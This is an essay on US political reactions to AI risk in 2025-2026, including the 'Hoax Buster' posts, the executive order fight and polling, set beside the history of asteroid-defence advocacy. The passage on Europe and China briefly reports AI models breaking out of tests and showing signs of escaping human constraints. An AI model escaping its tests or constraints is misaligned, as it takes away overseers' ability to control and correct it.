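In November 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on what he mockingly called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) in *Fortune*. He relied on research by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a few donors close to effective altruism. Sacks also pointed out that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and took this as a sign that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion.

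The funding is real, and as with the cult charge, it is a fair reason to discount agreement among the groups that receive it. The comparison with China is much weaker, because the two countries differ in economic growth, media and trust in government, which could all affect opinion. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. If he is right, the campaign has failed, because few people worry most about the danger it has spent its money on.

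The administration also acted in line with what Sacks said. Platformer describes officials pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency. But Sacks had reasons to oppose such rules that did not depend on any theory about doomers. He had argued all along that they would slow American companies and help China. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* also reports that he remained financially tied to a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI.

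### How Mythos changed minds in May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos, a model that was extremely good at finding ways to break into computer systems, moved the Trump administration toward overseeing AI after years of argument had failed to. Anthropic offered Mythos to only about 50 companies, and the White House opposed a plan to expand access to 120. In early May the *New York Times* reported that the administration was considering a formal government review of new models before release, an idea of Biden's that Trump's officials had mocked.

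Their fears were practical. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, was receptive. The ridicule had mainly targeted talk of extinction, and it gave officials no reason to ignore a threat to banks. Their change of mind therefore shows that mockery could not stop them from taking seriously a specific danger that agencies could check for themselves, not that they had come to believe the warnings about human extinction.

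Sacks, who had by then left his post but still advised the president, fought back with both ridicule and argument. The Standard reports his view that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to build a permanent new bureaucracy in Washington. He also said government approval would solve a nonexistent problem, since companies were already withholding such models from the public.

On 21 May Trump called off an executive order that officials had prepared for months. Semafor attributed the reversal to Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, though Musk denied responsibility. OpenAI had supported the order, which would not have required companies to get a licence. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) attributes the reversal in its headline to feedback against "doomers", a common term of mockery, but Trump gave a different reason. He told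 reporters that America was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead".

The companies objected mainly to a review that could last 90 days. Leading developers release major models every few months, so a wait that long could use up much of the time before the next release. Companies would have objected to this even if nobody had used the label "doomer", though the label may have made the objection more attractive to a president who dislikes experts telling him what he can't do.

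Mockery did not block the executive order entirely either. *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes executives at several of the largest AI companies warning the White House that models were becoming more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Wiles and Bessent then persuaded Trump to sign a more limited version in early June. According to Basu (2026) in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Trump weakened the review after Sacks and industry leaders argued that three months was an eternity in AI and that China would race ahead.

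### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The posts had 169 million views within five days, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for the problem, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

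Critics soon attacked Coxon himself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), at first believed the story of a programmer frightened by his own work. But in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" and said allies had helped him choose his moment. Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Sacks and the other hosts of the technology podcast *All-In* spent much of an episode portraying the reaction as a campaign by doomers.

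Even Goertzel thought Coxon's fear was heartfelt. Somebody who has worried about AI for years can still be right, and people with something important to say often plan how to say it. If Coxon and his supporters belonged to one network, their agreement counts for less, but that doesn't make Coxon a liar. A shared network also can't explain why the chief executive of his former employer largely agreed with him.

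No published poll seems to have measured whether the attacks made people trust Coxon less. The attacks had a more obvious effect on the language of the president, who was soon repeating the claim that somebody had manufactured the panic.

### The "Hoax Buster"

On Monday 14 September Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and called himself the "Hoax Buster". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was responding to calls from Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that day during an interview at the *All-In* conference, and assured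 the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

A hoax is a deliberate deception, so this was an accusation as well as a joke. Trump supported it by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question is a reason to doubt the accusation, because leaders have no selfish reason to invent a danger if the resulting rules would ruin their companies. Vance did suggest a motive in Paris, where he suspected that companies want rules in order to crush their competitors. But the rules can't both bankrupt the big companies and protect them, so Trump's argument and Vance's are inconsistent.

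Trump had commercial and strategic reasons to dismiss the warnings. *'I am the Hoax Buster'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and said that only China was happy about the campaign against them. Share prices slipped that morning because investors feared that companies would build more slowly. The administration was also in a long dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, so Amodei was already an opponent. Trump had resisted oversight of AI since his first day back in office, and the posts restated that policy in much cruder terms.

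### The split inside the administration

While Trump was calling the danger a hoax, some of his staff were planning for it. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, says senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to discuss possible guardrails. The Daily Beast's summary of the report says Wiles and Bessent began the meetings after Sacks outmanoeuvred them in May. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, later joined them in pressing for more oversight. These accounts rely on unnamed officials, who may have been trying to help their own side. In May, other sources had told The Daily Beast that Wiles and Bessent were undecided.

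Trump rejected a proposal for an industry-funded regulator on the advice of Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang. Musk had been calling for more oversight at the time, but someone can want oversight and still oppose a particular regulator. All three men ran companies with a great deal of money at stake in AI. Their advice explains the decision better than Trump's use of the word "hoax", which he also applied to climate change and his impeachments.

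If embarrassment keeps officials quiet, we would expect some to worry in private and say little in public, and Wiles and Bessent come close to this. But they worked for a president who had just called the worry a sick conspiracy, and staff who contradict a president in public can lose their jobs. That gave them a strong reason to keep quiet whether or not they minded being laughed at. If ridicule had an effect here, it was because it came from the president.

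### Superintelligence becomes the official word

Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump met the heads of the AI companies and they signed the "morally binding" agreement that *The Daily Show* mocked. On 29 September he also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump adopted the term, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used for what they feared, as a compliment to American industry.

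Early in October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Putting the intelligence chief in charge suggests that Trump is not certain the danger from AI is imaginary, although the force could also spend its time promoting the industry.

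The American testing centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described staff at the centre reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. This is probably a bigger problem for honest testing of AI models than the silly name.

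People found the name silly. On 13 November, after a telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the country, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied. In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) collected the jokes that followed, including one that Mullin was afraid Trump would bark at him for not using the president's "preferred computer pronoun". Hendrix thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking too. The ridicule had no visible effect on the policy, and in December agencies were still working out how to apply the order.

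*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that on 4 December Trump said he liked the word "superintelligence" because the technology was "not artificial, it's super". He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful" with it. Urging care is very different from dismissing the risks as a "hoax", but this was one aside, and he announced no new rule with it.

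### The bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
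- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to outsiders, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of these proposals is law, and Trump's opposition makes it unlikely that one will become law soon. But they go much further than the order Trump cancelled in May. Legislators responded to a campaign of ridicule by proposing tougher rules, so the ridicule has at least not kept all of them away from the subject. However, Schiff and Trahan are Democrats, who have little to lose when Trump mocks something. The number of Republicans who privately support such a bill but won't put their names to it would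 be a better sign of the ridicule's effect, but nobody outside Congress knows that number.

### Europe and China

Governments elsewhere heard the same jokes about AI but chose different policies. The day after Trump's posts, Euronews' *Enter the Hoax Buster* (2026) contrasted them with calls from Europe and China for guardrails.

Commercial interest predicts who resisted AI regulation better than susceptibility to ridicule does. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month, after both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests. Ridicule can influence Europeans too, but most of the companies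 that their rules would burden are American. In 2023, when European governments were still negotiating the EU's AI law, France and Germany tried to weaken the parts about the most general models, and each had a promising AI company of its own to protect.

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

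The essay in the Chinese Communist Party's journal matters for the American debate because the fear of losing to China is the most serious reason Trump and Sacks give for moving fast. In September Trump claimed that China's president, Xi Jinping, had promised not to obstruct AI but, as Stan pointed out, gave no source. The essay isn't government policy, and China may have tactical reasons to recommend caution while its companies are behind. Even so, because it expresses the same worry as Americans concerned about AI, it is harder to argue that they are helping China.

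### Is AI safety becoming a partisan cause?

Some people inside the AI companies fear that warnings about catastrophe will come to sound like attacks on Trump, according to Basu. Republican voters might then reject the warnings out of loyalty, and officials might avoid the subject as the other party's cause. Something like this happened with climate change. In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that global warming had begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans.

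Opinion on AI was not divided this way before 2026. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A week after Trump's posts, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't establish that a gap opened up. Republicans could be just as likely to worry about AI but less likely to call the risk very serious.

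Another poll from that week is more reassuring, because it found that voters in both parties largely agreed on what they wanted from AI policy. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September, and 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The parties differed much more on Trump's own handling of AI policy, which 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of. Another 42% of Republicans weren't sure.

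Voters don't clearly trust either party more on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that in September voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle it. In October, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found a small advantage for Democrats, though many people trusted neither party or didn't know. The group also found that favourable views of AI had risen from 42% to 46% in a month. Other AI news that month could explain the rise, though Trump's supporters might credit his posts.

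If Trump hoped to stop the public from worrying about AI, he has not succeeded so far. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

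Not all Republican politicians have followed him either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. Kahn (2026) observed in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that much of Trump's movement favours regulating AI. Many of its members distrust large technology companies, which gives them a reason to worry about AI that doesn't come from effective altruists or Democrats.

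Money may divide the parties more than ridicule does. Sacks has endorsed a campaign operation with more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who want tougher rules. A Republican senator who can tolerate being called a doomer may still fear a well-funded primary opponent. If Republicans in Congress abandon the issue over the next few years, it will be hard to tell whether they did so because they feared the president's ridicule or his donors' spending.

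## How did asteroid defence gain credibility after being laughed at?

Around 1990, US Vice President Dan Quayle told a meeting of aerospace engineers that he was concerned about asteroids hitting the Earth. Columnists and comedians, who already made fun of Quayle, ridiculed this too. Quayle reportedly became angry with Pete Worden, the aide who had arranged the speech. Asteroid defence has since become one of the most popular things NASA does. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans said that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for the agency, compared with 12% for sending astronauts back to the Moon.

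The story about Quayle comes from Clark Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), the fullest account of the years when people laughed at asteroid defence. Chapman, a planetary scientist, took part in the events he describes. He co-wrote a book that helped bring the danger to Congress's attention, some of the rejections he reports were of his own work, and he wanted NASA to spend more on finding asteroids. But he had received no money to study the subject, and he thought disease, accidents and war were more urgent problems.

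Chapman estimates that an asteroid or comet more than a mile wide hits the Earth once every few hundred thousand years. The dust from such an impact could dim sunlight for months and ruin harvests worldwide, and billions of people might starve.

### Rejections and an unfinished report

In 1988 Chapman and David Morrison, an astronomer at NASA, submitted a short paper about the present danger from impacts to a conference on mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared that talk of a modern catastrophe would distort a rational discussion of what killed the dinosaurs. After an appeal, Chapman and Morrison were allowed a poster but not a talk. They later sent a full article to *Science*, one of the two best-known scientific journals, which rejected it without review. Chapman says the journal never explained this satisfactorily.

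Stigma could explain both rejections, but so could ordinary editorial caution. Leading journals turn down many papers without review, and the conference organisers already had a heated dispute to manage. The rival journal *Nature* published the article in January 1994.

NASA was no more welcoming. Congress had ordered two studies of the danger, and in spring 1993 the agency sent it brief, "watered-down" reports on them, printed few copies and issued no press releases. Chapman thinks NASA kept its distance at least partly because of the giggle factor and a controversy over nuclear weapons. He also attributes it to Wesley Huntress, who ran NASA's space science and thought the search for dangerous asteroids competed with the basic research he preferred. That view would have made Huntress reluctant to fund the search even if nobody had joked about it.

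Earlier, in 1981, NASA held a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, where scientists estimated the danger from asteroids and discussed using nuclear explosives to stop one. They wrote a 90-page draft report, but NASA never released it. Chapman later interviewed several of those involved, including the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report. Some people had suspected that the nuclear explosives were the reason. Without Chapman's interviews, the missing report would look like good evidence that NASA was avoiding an embarrassing subject.

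Congress had its own reasons for doing little. Cosmic Tusk's *Adults in Charge?* reprints parts of a 1994 book chapter co-written by Lori Garver, later NASA's deputy administrator. The chapter says that anyone asking governments for money had to overcome the "giggle factor", and that voters were not writing in to complain that an asteroid had killed a relative. Even members of Congress who accepted that a major impact was only a matter of time felt no urgency about it.

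### Edward Teller's bombs

The controversy over nuclear weapons centred on Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb. He had championed "Star Wars", the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. In January 1992 Teller dominated a NASA workshop on stopping asteroids, held at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

Morrison (2003) recalls that the meeting opened badly. Lowell Wood, Teller's protégé, had claimed that objects only four metres wide were reaching the ground and killing hundreds of people a year. People would have noticed so many deaths, and Morrison and Shoemaker pointed out in the first session that objects of that size nearly always break up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Nobody asked them any questions, and most of the weapons scientists then presented ways to shoot down four-metre asteroids at the last moment. Some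 astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that these asteroids were about the size of a missile. For the largest asteroids, Teller suggested a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet developed.

The organisers kept reporters out, which made the reporters more suspicious. The Cold War had just ended, and critics thought the weapons laboratories were looking for a new reason to exist. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Critics distrusted the laboratories' motives more than they ridiculed the threat, and somebody who took asteroids seriously could share that distrust.

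Most of the astronomers responded by separating the search for asteroids from the question of how to stop one. Chapman asked the organisers to leave his name off the workshop's report. Carl Sagan warned that a method for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Within a year Teller accepted that searching with ordinary ground-based telescopes made sense. At a meeting in Sicily in 1993, he and his critics signed a statement that the threat was real and that the world should build such telescopes. It added that "many of us", which Morrison says meant nearly everyone except Teller, thought building and testing defences could wait.

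The little evidence on public opinion suggests that the separation was wise. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993) describes a survey of 200 students at the University of Oregon in late 1992. The students modestly supported searching for asteroids but largely opposed weapons in space, even for deflecting one. To the researchers' surprise, the students found the scientists credible. The students had just read seven pages of press articles on the subject and were not typical of the public, but the jokes had plainly not made the scientists impossible to believe. Only about a quarter of the students had heard of the danger before, so obscurity may have been a bigger problem than ridicule.

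### Evidence from the dinosaurs

A few scientists had seen the danger much earlier. In 1941 the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about the prospect of an asteroid a few miles wide hitting the Earth, and in the late 1960s engineering students at MIT planned how to stop one. Neither changed policy. Europhysics News (2001) explains that people generally thought the craters on the Earth and Moon were volcanic, so there seemed to be little evidence of a risk.

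Space exploration removed that objection. Spacecraft photographed craters on Mars and Mercury, and Shoemaker and others showed that Meteor Crater in Arizona came from an impact. Scientists used rocks that astronauts brought back from the Moon to date its surfaces, then counted the craters on each surface to work out how often large objects hit the Earth and Moon.

In June 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* about a 65-million-year-old layer of clay at Gubbio in Italy. The clay contained unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is much rarer in the Earth's crust than in asteroids. They concluded that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth and killed the dinosaurs. In 1991 geologists identified the crater, which is about 200 kilometres across and buried at Chicxulub in Mexico.

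The Snowmass workshop might well have happened without this discovery. NASA's advisers proposed a study of the danger in the same month as the Alvarez paper, and Chapman knows of no evidence that the Alvarezes' work prompted it. The Alvarez team mattered more for persuading everybody else, because after Chicxulub a sceptic could no longer say that such impacts didn't happen. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) calls the crater the most likely spark for the growing interest in preventing impacts. But this took time, and in 1988 the dispute about the dinosaurs gave conference organisers a reason to keep the present danger off the programme.

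### A plan with a price

In 1989 a NASA press release exaggerated how close a small asteroid had come to hitting the Earth, and newspapers around the world reported it. The next year, after lobbying by aerospace engineers, the US House science committee told NASA to study how to find and stop dangerous asteroids. The committee's chairman, George Brown, and his staff member Terry Dawson kept pressing the subject for years.

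Morrison led the study on finding asteroids, which produced NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* in 1992. The name came from a fictional warning system in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. The committee proposed six telescopes around the world, each with a mirror about 2.5 metres wide. NASA put the cost of each at $6 million for the telescope and building, $1 million for electronic detectors and $1 million for computers. With a $2 million operations centre, the total came to $50 million, plus about $10 million a year in running costs. Within 25 years, the telescopes would find about 90% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. The committee thought other countries should pay more than half.

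Anyone who wanted to reduce the danger could now ask for something specific and fairly cheap, but a good plan wasn't enough to secure the money. In 1992 NASA offered $1.5 million to improve existing searches, and by the time it awarded the money in 1993, the sum had shrunk to less than $500,000. Congress ended the search for alien signals the same year, so asteroid researchers were not the only ones who struggled to fund an unusual project.

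### Comparing asteroids with aeroplanes

The 1994 article in *Nature*, by Chapman and Morrison, compared impacts with dangers that governments already took seriously. Their chapter with the psychologist Paul Slovic shows how the calculation works. Suppose that an impact large enough to ruin harvests worldwide happens once in 500,000 years and kills 1.5 billion people, a little over a quarter of the population at the time. On average, that is

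1,500,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 3,000 deaths a year.

There were about 5.5 billion people in the world, so each person's risk was about 1 in 1.8 million a year, or 1 in 26,000 over a life of 70 years. Morrison and colleagues also counted deaths from the giant waves that smaller impacts in the ocean would cause, and arrived at about 1 in 20,000. In testimony to Congress, Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, set this beside an American's chances of dying in other ways:

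| Cause of death | Chance |
|---|---|
| Road accident | 1 in 100 |
| Murder | 1 in 300 |
| Electric shock | 1 in 5,000 |
| Plane crash | 1 in 20,000 |
| Impact of an asteroid or comet | 1 in 20,000 |
| Flooding | 1 in 30,000 |
| Tornado | 1 in 60,000 |

The asteroid figure is much less certain than the others because nobody knew how large an impact had to be to cause a worldwide famine, and different assumptions gave risks from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. Still, scientists could check how often impacts happen by counting craters and asteroids, an advantage that AI risk researchers don't have.

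The comparison with aeroplanes can also mislead, because aircraft crashes kill people nearly every year, whereas asteroids have killed few people, if any, in recorded history. Teller remarked in 1995 that mathematicians find it easy to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous disaster, but politicians look mainly at what will happen during their terms of office. Morrison similarly wrote in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison, 2005) that an average number of deaths per year means little to most people, who want to know when and where the next impact will happen. Astronomers can answer that question by searching for asteroids, because they can calculate the path of each one they find for about a century ahead.

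The same arithmetic showed astronomers that they should look for asteroids one or two kilometres wide, which posed most of the risk and which ordinary telescopes can find decades before they hit. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs would kill everybody, but it happens only about once in 100 million years, so it averaged about 50 deaths a year for the population of the time. Explosions like the one that flattened a Siberian forest near the Tunguska river in 1908 are far more frequent, but they usually happen over empty land or sea and averaged only tens of deaths a year. In 1994, Sagan and Ostro thought the search well worth doing because it was "so cheap" compared with much else that people spend money on.

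### A comet hits Jupiter

In 1993 Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and the amateur astronomer David Levy discovered Shoemaker-Levy 9, a comet that had broken into pieces while orbiting Jupiter. The pieces hit the planet over about a week in July 1994. They left dark spots as large as the Earth, which amateur astronomers could see from their gardens.

Chapman thinks this made the public see impacts as a real possibility rather than a theoretical curiosity. The argument about the dinosaurs required people to trust geologists about something that happened 65 million years ago, but anyone with a small telescope could see the marks on Jupiter. Some members of Congress were also impressed, and asked NASA for a new plan before the last pieces had hit.

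Shoemaker led the new study. NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report* proposed a faster search using better electronics and some help from the Air Force, at a cost to NASA of about $60 million over 15 years. NASA sent the report to Congress in August 1995 but advised against starting because money was short. By then the Republicans had won the House, Brown was no longer chairman and Dawson had left. NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) lists hearings on asteroids in March 1993 and May 1998, and none between them.

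Landis, Johnson and Fast correctly say in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that NASA set up its search programme in the wake of the comet, although NASA took four years to do so. The comet made the danger believable but did not persuade NASA to pay for a proper search.

### The false alarm of March 1998

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden of the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's asteroid observations, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and might hit it. According to EarthSky, he meant to ask the small group who track asteroids for more observations, but the news spread quickly. Headlines around the world warned of disaster. By the next day, Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California had worked out that it could not hit the Earth.

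Chapman told Congress that May that the observations needed to rule out an impact had been on the internet for two and a half months. The few astronomers who did such calculations had not had time to look at them closely. Many newspapers wrongly reported that newly found photographs had settled the matter. Chapman used the astronomers' mistake to argue for more money, because a bigger search would find far more asteroids that somebody would have to check.

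The members of Congress at the hearing accepted that argument. Both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger, and an official promised that the agency would do better. Chapman thought the press had lost some faith in astronomers, but nobody seems to have measured whether the public had. The damage was probably small, because the error lasted a day and no government had spent anything on it.

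Other mistakes also brought asteroid researchers attention. The exaggerated press release of 1989 came before the order for the first studies, and a mistaken warning about Comet Swift-Tuttle in 1992 helped put the subject on the cover of *Newsweek*. False alarms do not always help, though. In December 1989 a Chinese news agency mistranslated a report and announced that an asteroid was about to hit China, which reportedly caused panic in places. Astronomers could recover from such errors partly because they could show within hours or days exactly what had gone wrong.

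Astronomers also changed how they announced dangers. Richard Binzel of MIT had devised a hazard scale before the 1998 alarm. At a meeting in Turin in June 1999, astronomers adopted a revised version, the Torino scale, which rates an object from 0 to 10 according to its chance of hitting the Earth and the energy it would release. Zero means the chance is negligible or the object is too small to matter, and 8 to 10 mean an impact is certain. The International Astronomical Union offered to have specialists check any worrying calculation within 72 hours, before astronomers announced it. Later, computers in California and Italy began to calculate the risks independently, so that astronomers could compare the results and find errors.

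Checking did not prevent every false alarm. In November 2000 astronomers followed the new procedure and announced that a small object had a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the Earth in 2030. They withdrew the warning a day later, after someone found older observations of the object. Their calculation had been correct for the evidence they had, which made the mistake easier to defend.

### Did the films make the difference?

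*Deep Impact*, about a comet, opened two weeks before the hearing in May 1998, and *Armageddon*, about an asteroid the size of Texas, opened in July. The makers of *Deep Impact* consulted the Shoemakers and got most of the science right. Chapman called *Armageddon* preposterous in almost every respect. Both films presented the danger as a reason for heroism, so they gave audiences something other than a joke to associate with asteroids. A reporter suspected Marsden of inventing the false alarm to promote one of the films.

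Chapman thought that few people remained unaware of the danger after the films, but he had no survey to show whether the films made people take it more seriously. No new policy followed an earlier film, *Meteor* (1979), though it came out before the Alvarez paper and before there was any plan that a government could have paid for. The subcommittee arranged its hearing in response to the false alarm, but the publicity for *Deep Impact* may have encouraged members to attend.

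NASA had also begun to change its mind before either the false alarm or the films. After a planning meeting in May 1997, it adopted the goal of finding 90% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, but at first it provided hardly any money for this. Early in 1998 Carl Pilcher, an official who wanted NASA to do more, called a meeting about the search. It was set for 17 March, which turned out to be six days after the false alarm. Afterwards NASA said it would roughly double its spending, and in July it announced a new office for the work. The false alarm and the hearing probably made NASA put money behind a goal it already had, which was easier because the search had become cheap. Military involvement had embarrassed the field at Los Alamos six years earlier, but the most effective telescope was now run by LINEAR, an Air Force-backed project in New Mexico that was already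 making more than half of the world's discoveries.

### From a few million dollars to a space telescope

NASA aimed to find the large asteroids by the end of 2008. Astronomers had found more than 600 by October 2002, according to a U.S. House hearing. Morrison wrote in 2005 that people now regarded the search as a "no brainer", though they hadn't when he first proposed it. NASA missed the deadline by a few years. A 2011 study, whose abstract the National Space Society reprints, estimated that there were about 981 of these asteroids and that astronomers had found over 90% of them. Chapman had told Congress that there were at least 2,000, so the early estimates of the danger were probably too high.

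The NASA scientist Davide Farnocchia says in *Earth is safe from a devastating asteroid impact for 1,000 years (probably)* that none of the large asteroids found so far could hit the Earth in the next 100 years. The search showed that the remaining danger was much smaller than anyone could have known in 1990, although it did not make the Earth any safer.

In 2005 Congress gave NASA the harder task of finding 90% of the potentially dangerous objects more than 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. An object that size could destroy a region but not civilisation. Chapman (2003), in *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, had put the chance that an object more than 100 metres wide would hit the Earth this century at about 1%. Morrison thought the case for this search was less obvious, because smaller asteroids accounted for far fewer expected deaths and the telescopes would cost much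 more. Congress did not provide enough money for NASA to meet the deadline. The National Research Council said in 2010 that the question of how much to spend on this kind of insurance "requires a political, not a scientific, answer".

The money came later:

| Year | NASA's spending | What it was mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| About 1997 | $1.4–1.8 million | small telescope projects |
| About 2004 | $3 million | the search for 1-kilometre asteroids |
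| 2009 | $4 million | the same search, with the 2005 goal added |
| 2012 | $20 million | a larger search, partly to find asteroids that astronauts could visit |
| 2014 | $40 million | a larger search and more research on asteroids |
| 2019 | $150 million | the search and a test of deflection |

### Chelyabinsk, DART and 2024 YR4

On 15 February 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded high above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Nobody had seen it coming, because it approached from the direction of the Sun. The shock wave broke windows across the city and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with flying glass. At a House hearing soon afterwards, NASA's head, Charles Bolden, said a catastrophic impact was not an issue "we should worry about in the near term" (quoted in Marks, 2015, *Heaven Can't Wait*).

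Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg (2022), in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, note that NASA formally took on the job of defending the planet in 2016, after the Chelyabinsk meteor explosion. The explosion probably helped, but earlier funding also mattered. NASA's spending on near-Earth objects had already risen fivefold between 2009 and 2012, largely because President Obama wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid. In 2014 NASA's inspector general, who audits the agency, criticised it for running the programme with too few staff and too little organisation. NASA opened the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016 in direct response to that criticism.

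The office's best-known project was the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022) explains that the plan was to crash a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and change how long each orbit takes. On 26 September 2022 the spacecraft hit Dimorphos at about 6 kilometres a second. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds, and the collision shortened the orbit by about 32 minutes, from just under 12 hours. The mission cost about $325 million.

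Teller insisted in the 1990s that nobody could rely on a defence without trying it on a real asteroid, and DART supports that view. But DART needed no bomb, and it moved an asteroid that posed no danger to the Earth, as Morrison had urged. It also came after 24 years of organised searching, so people were less likely to see it as an excuse to build weapons.

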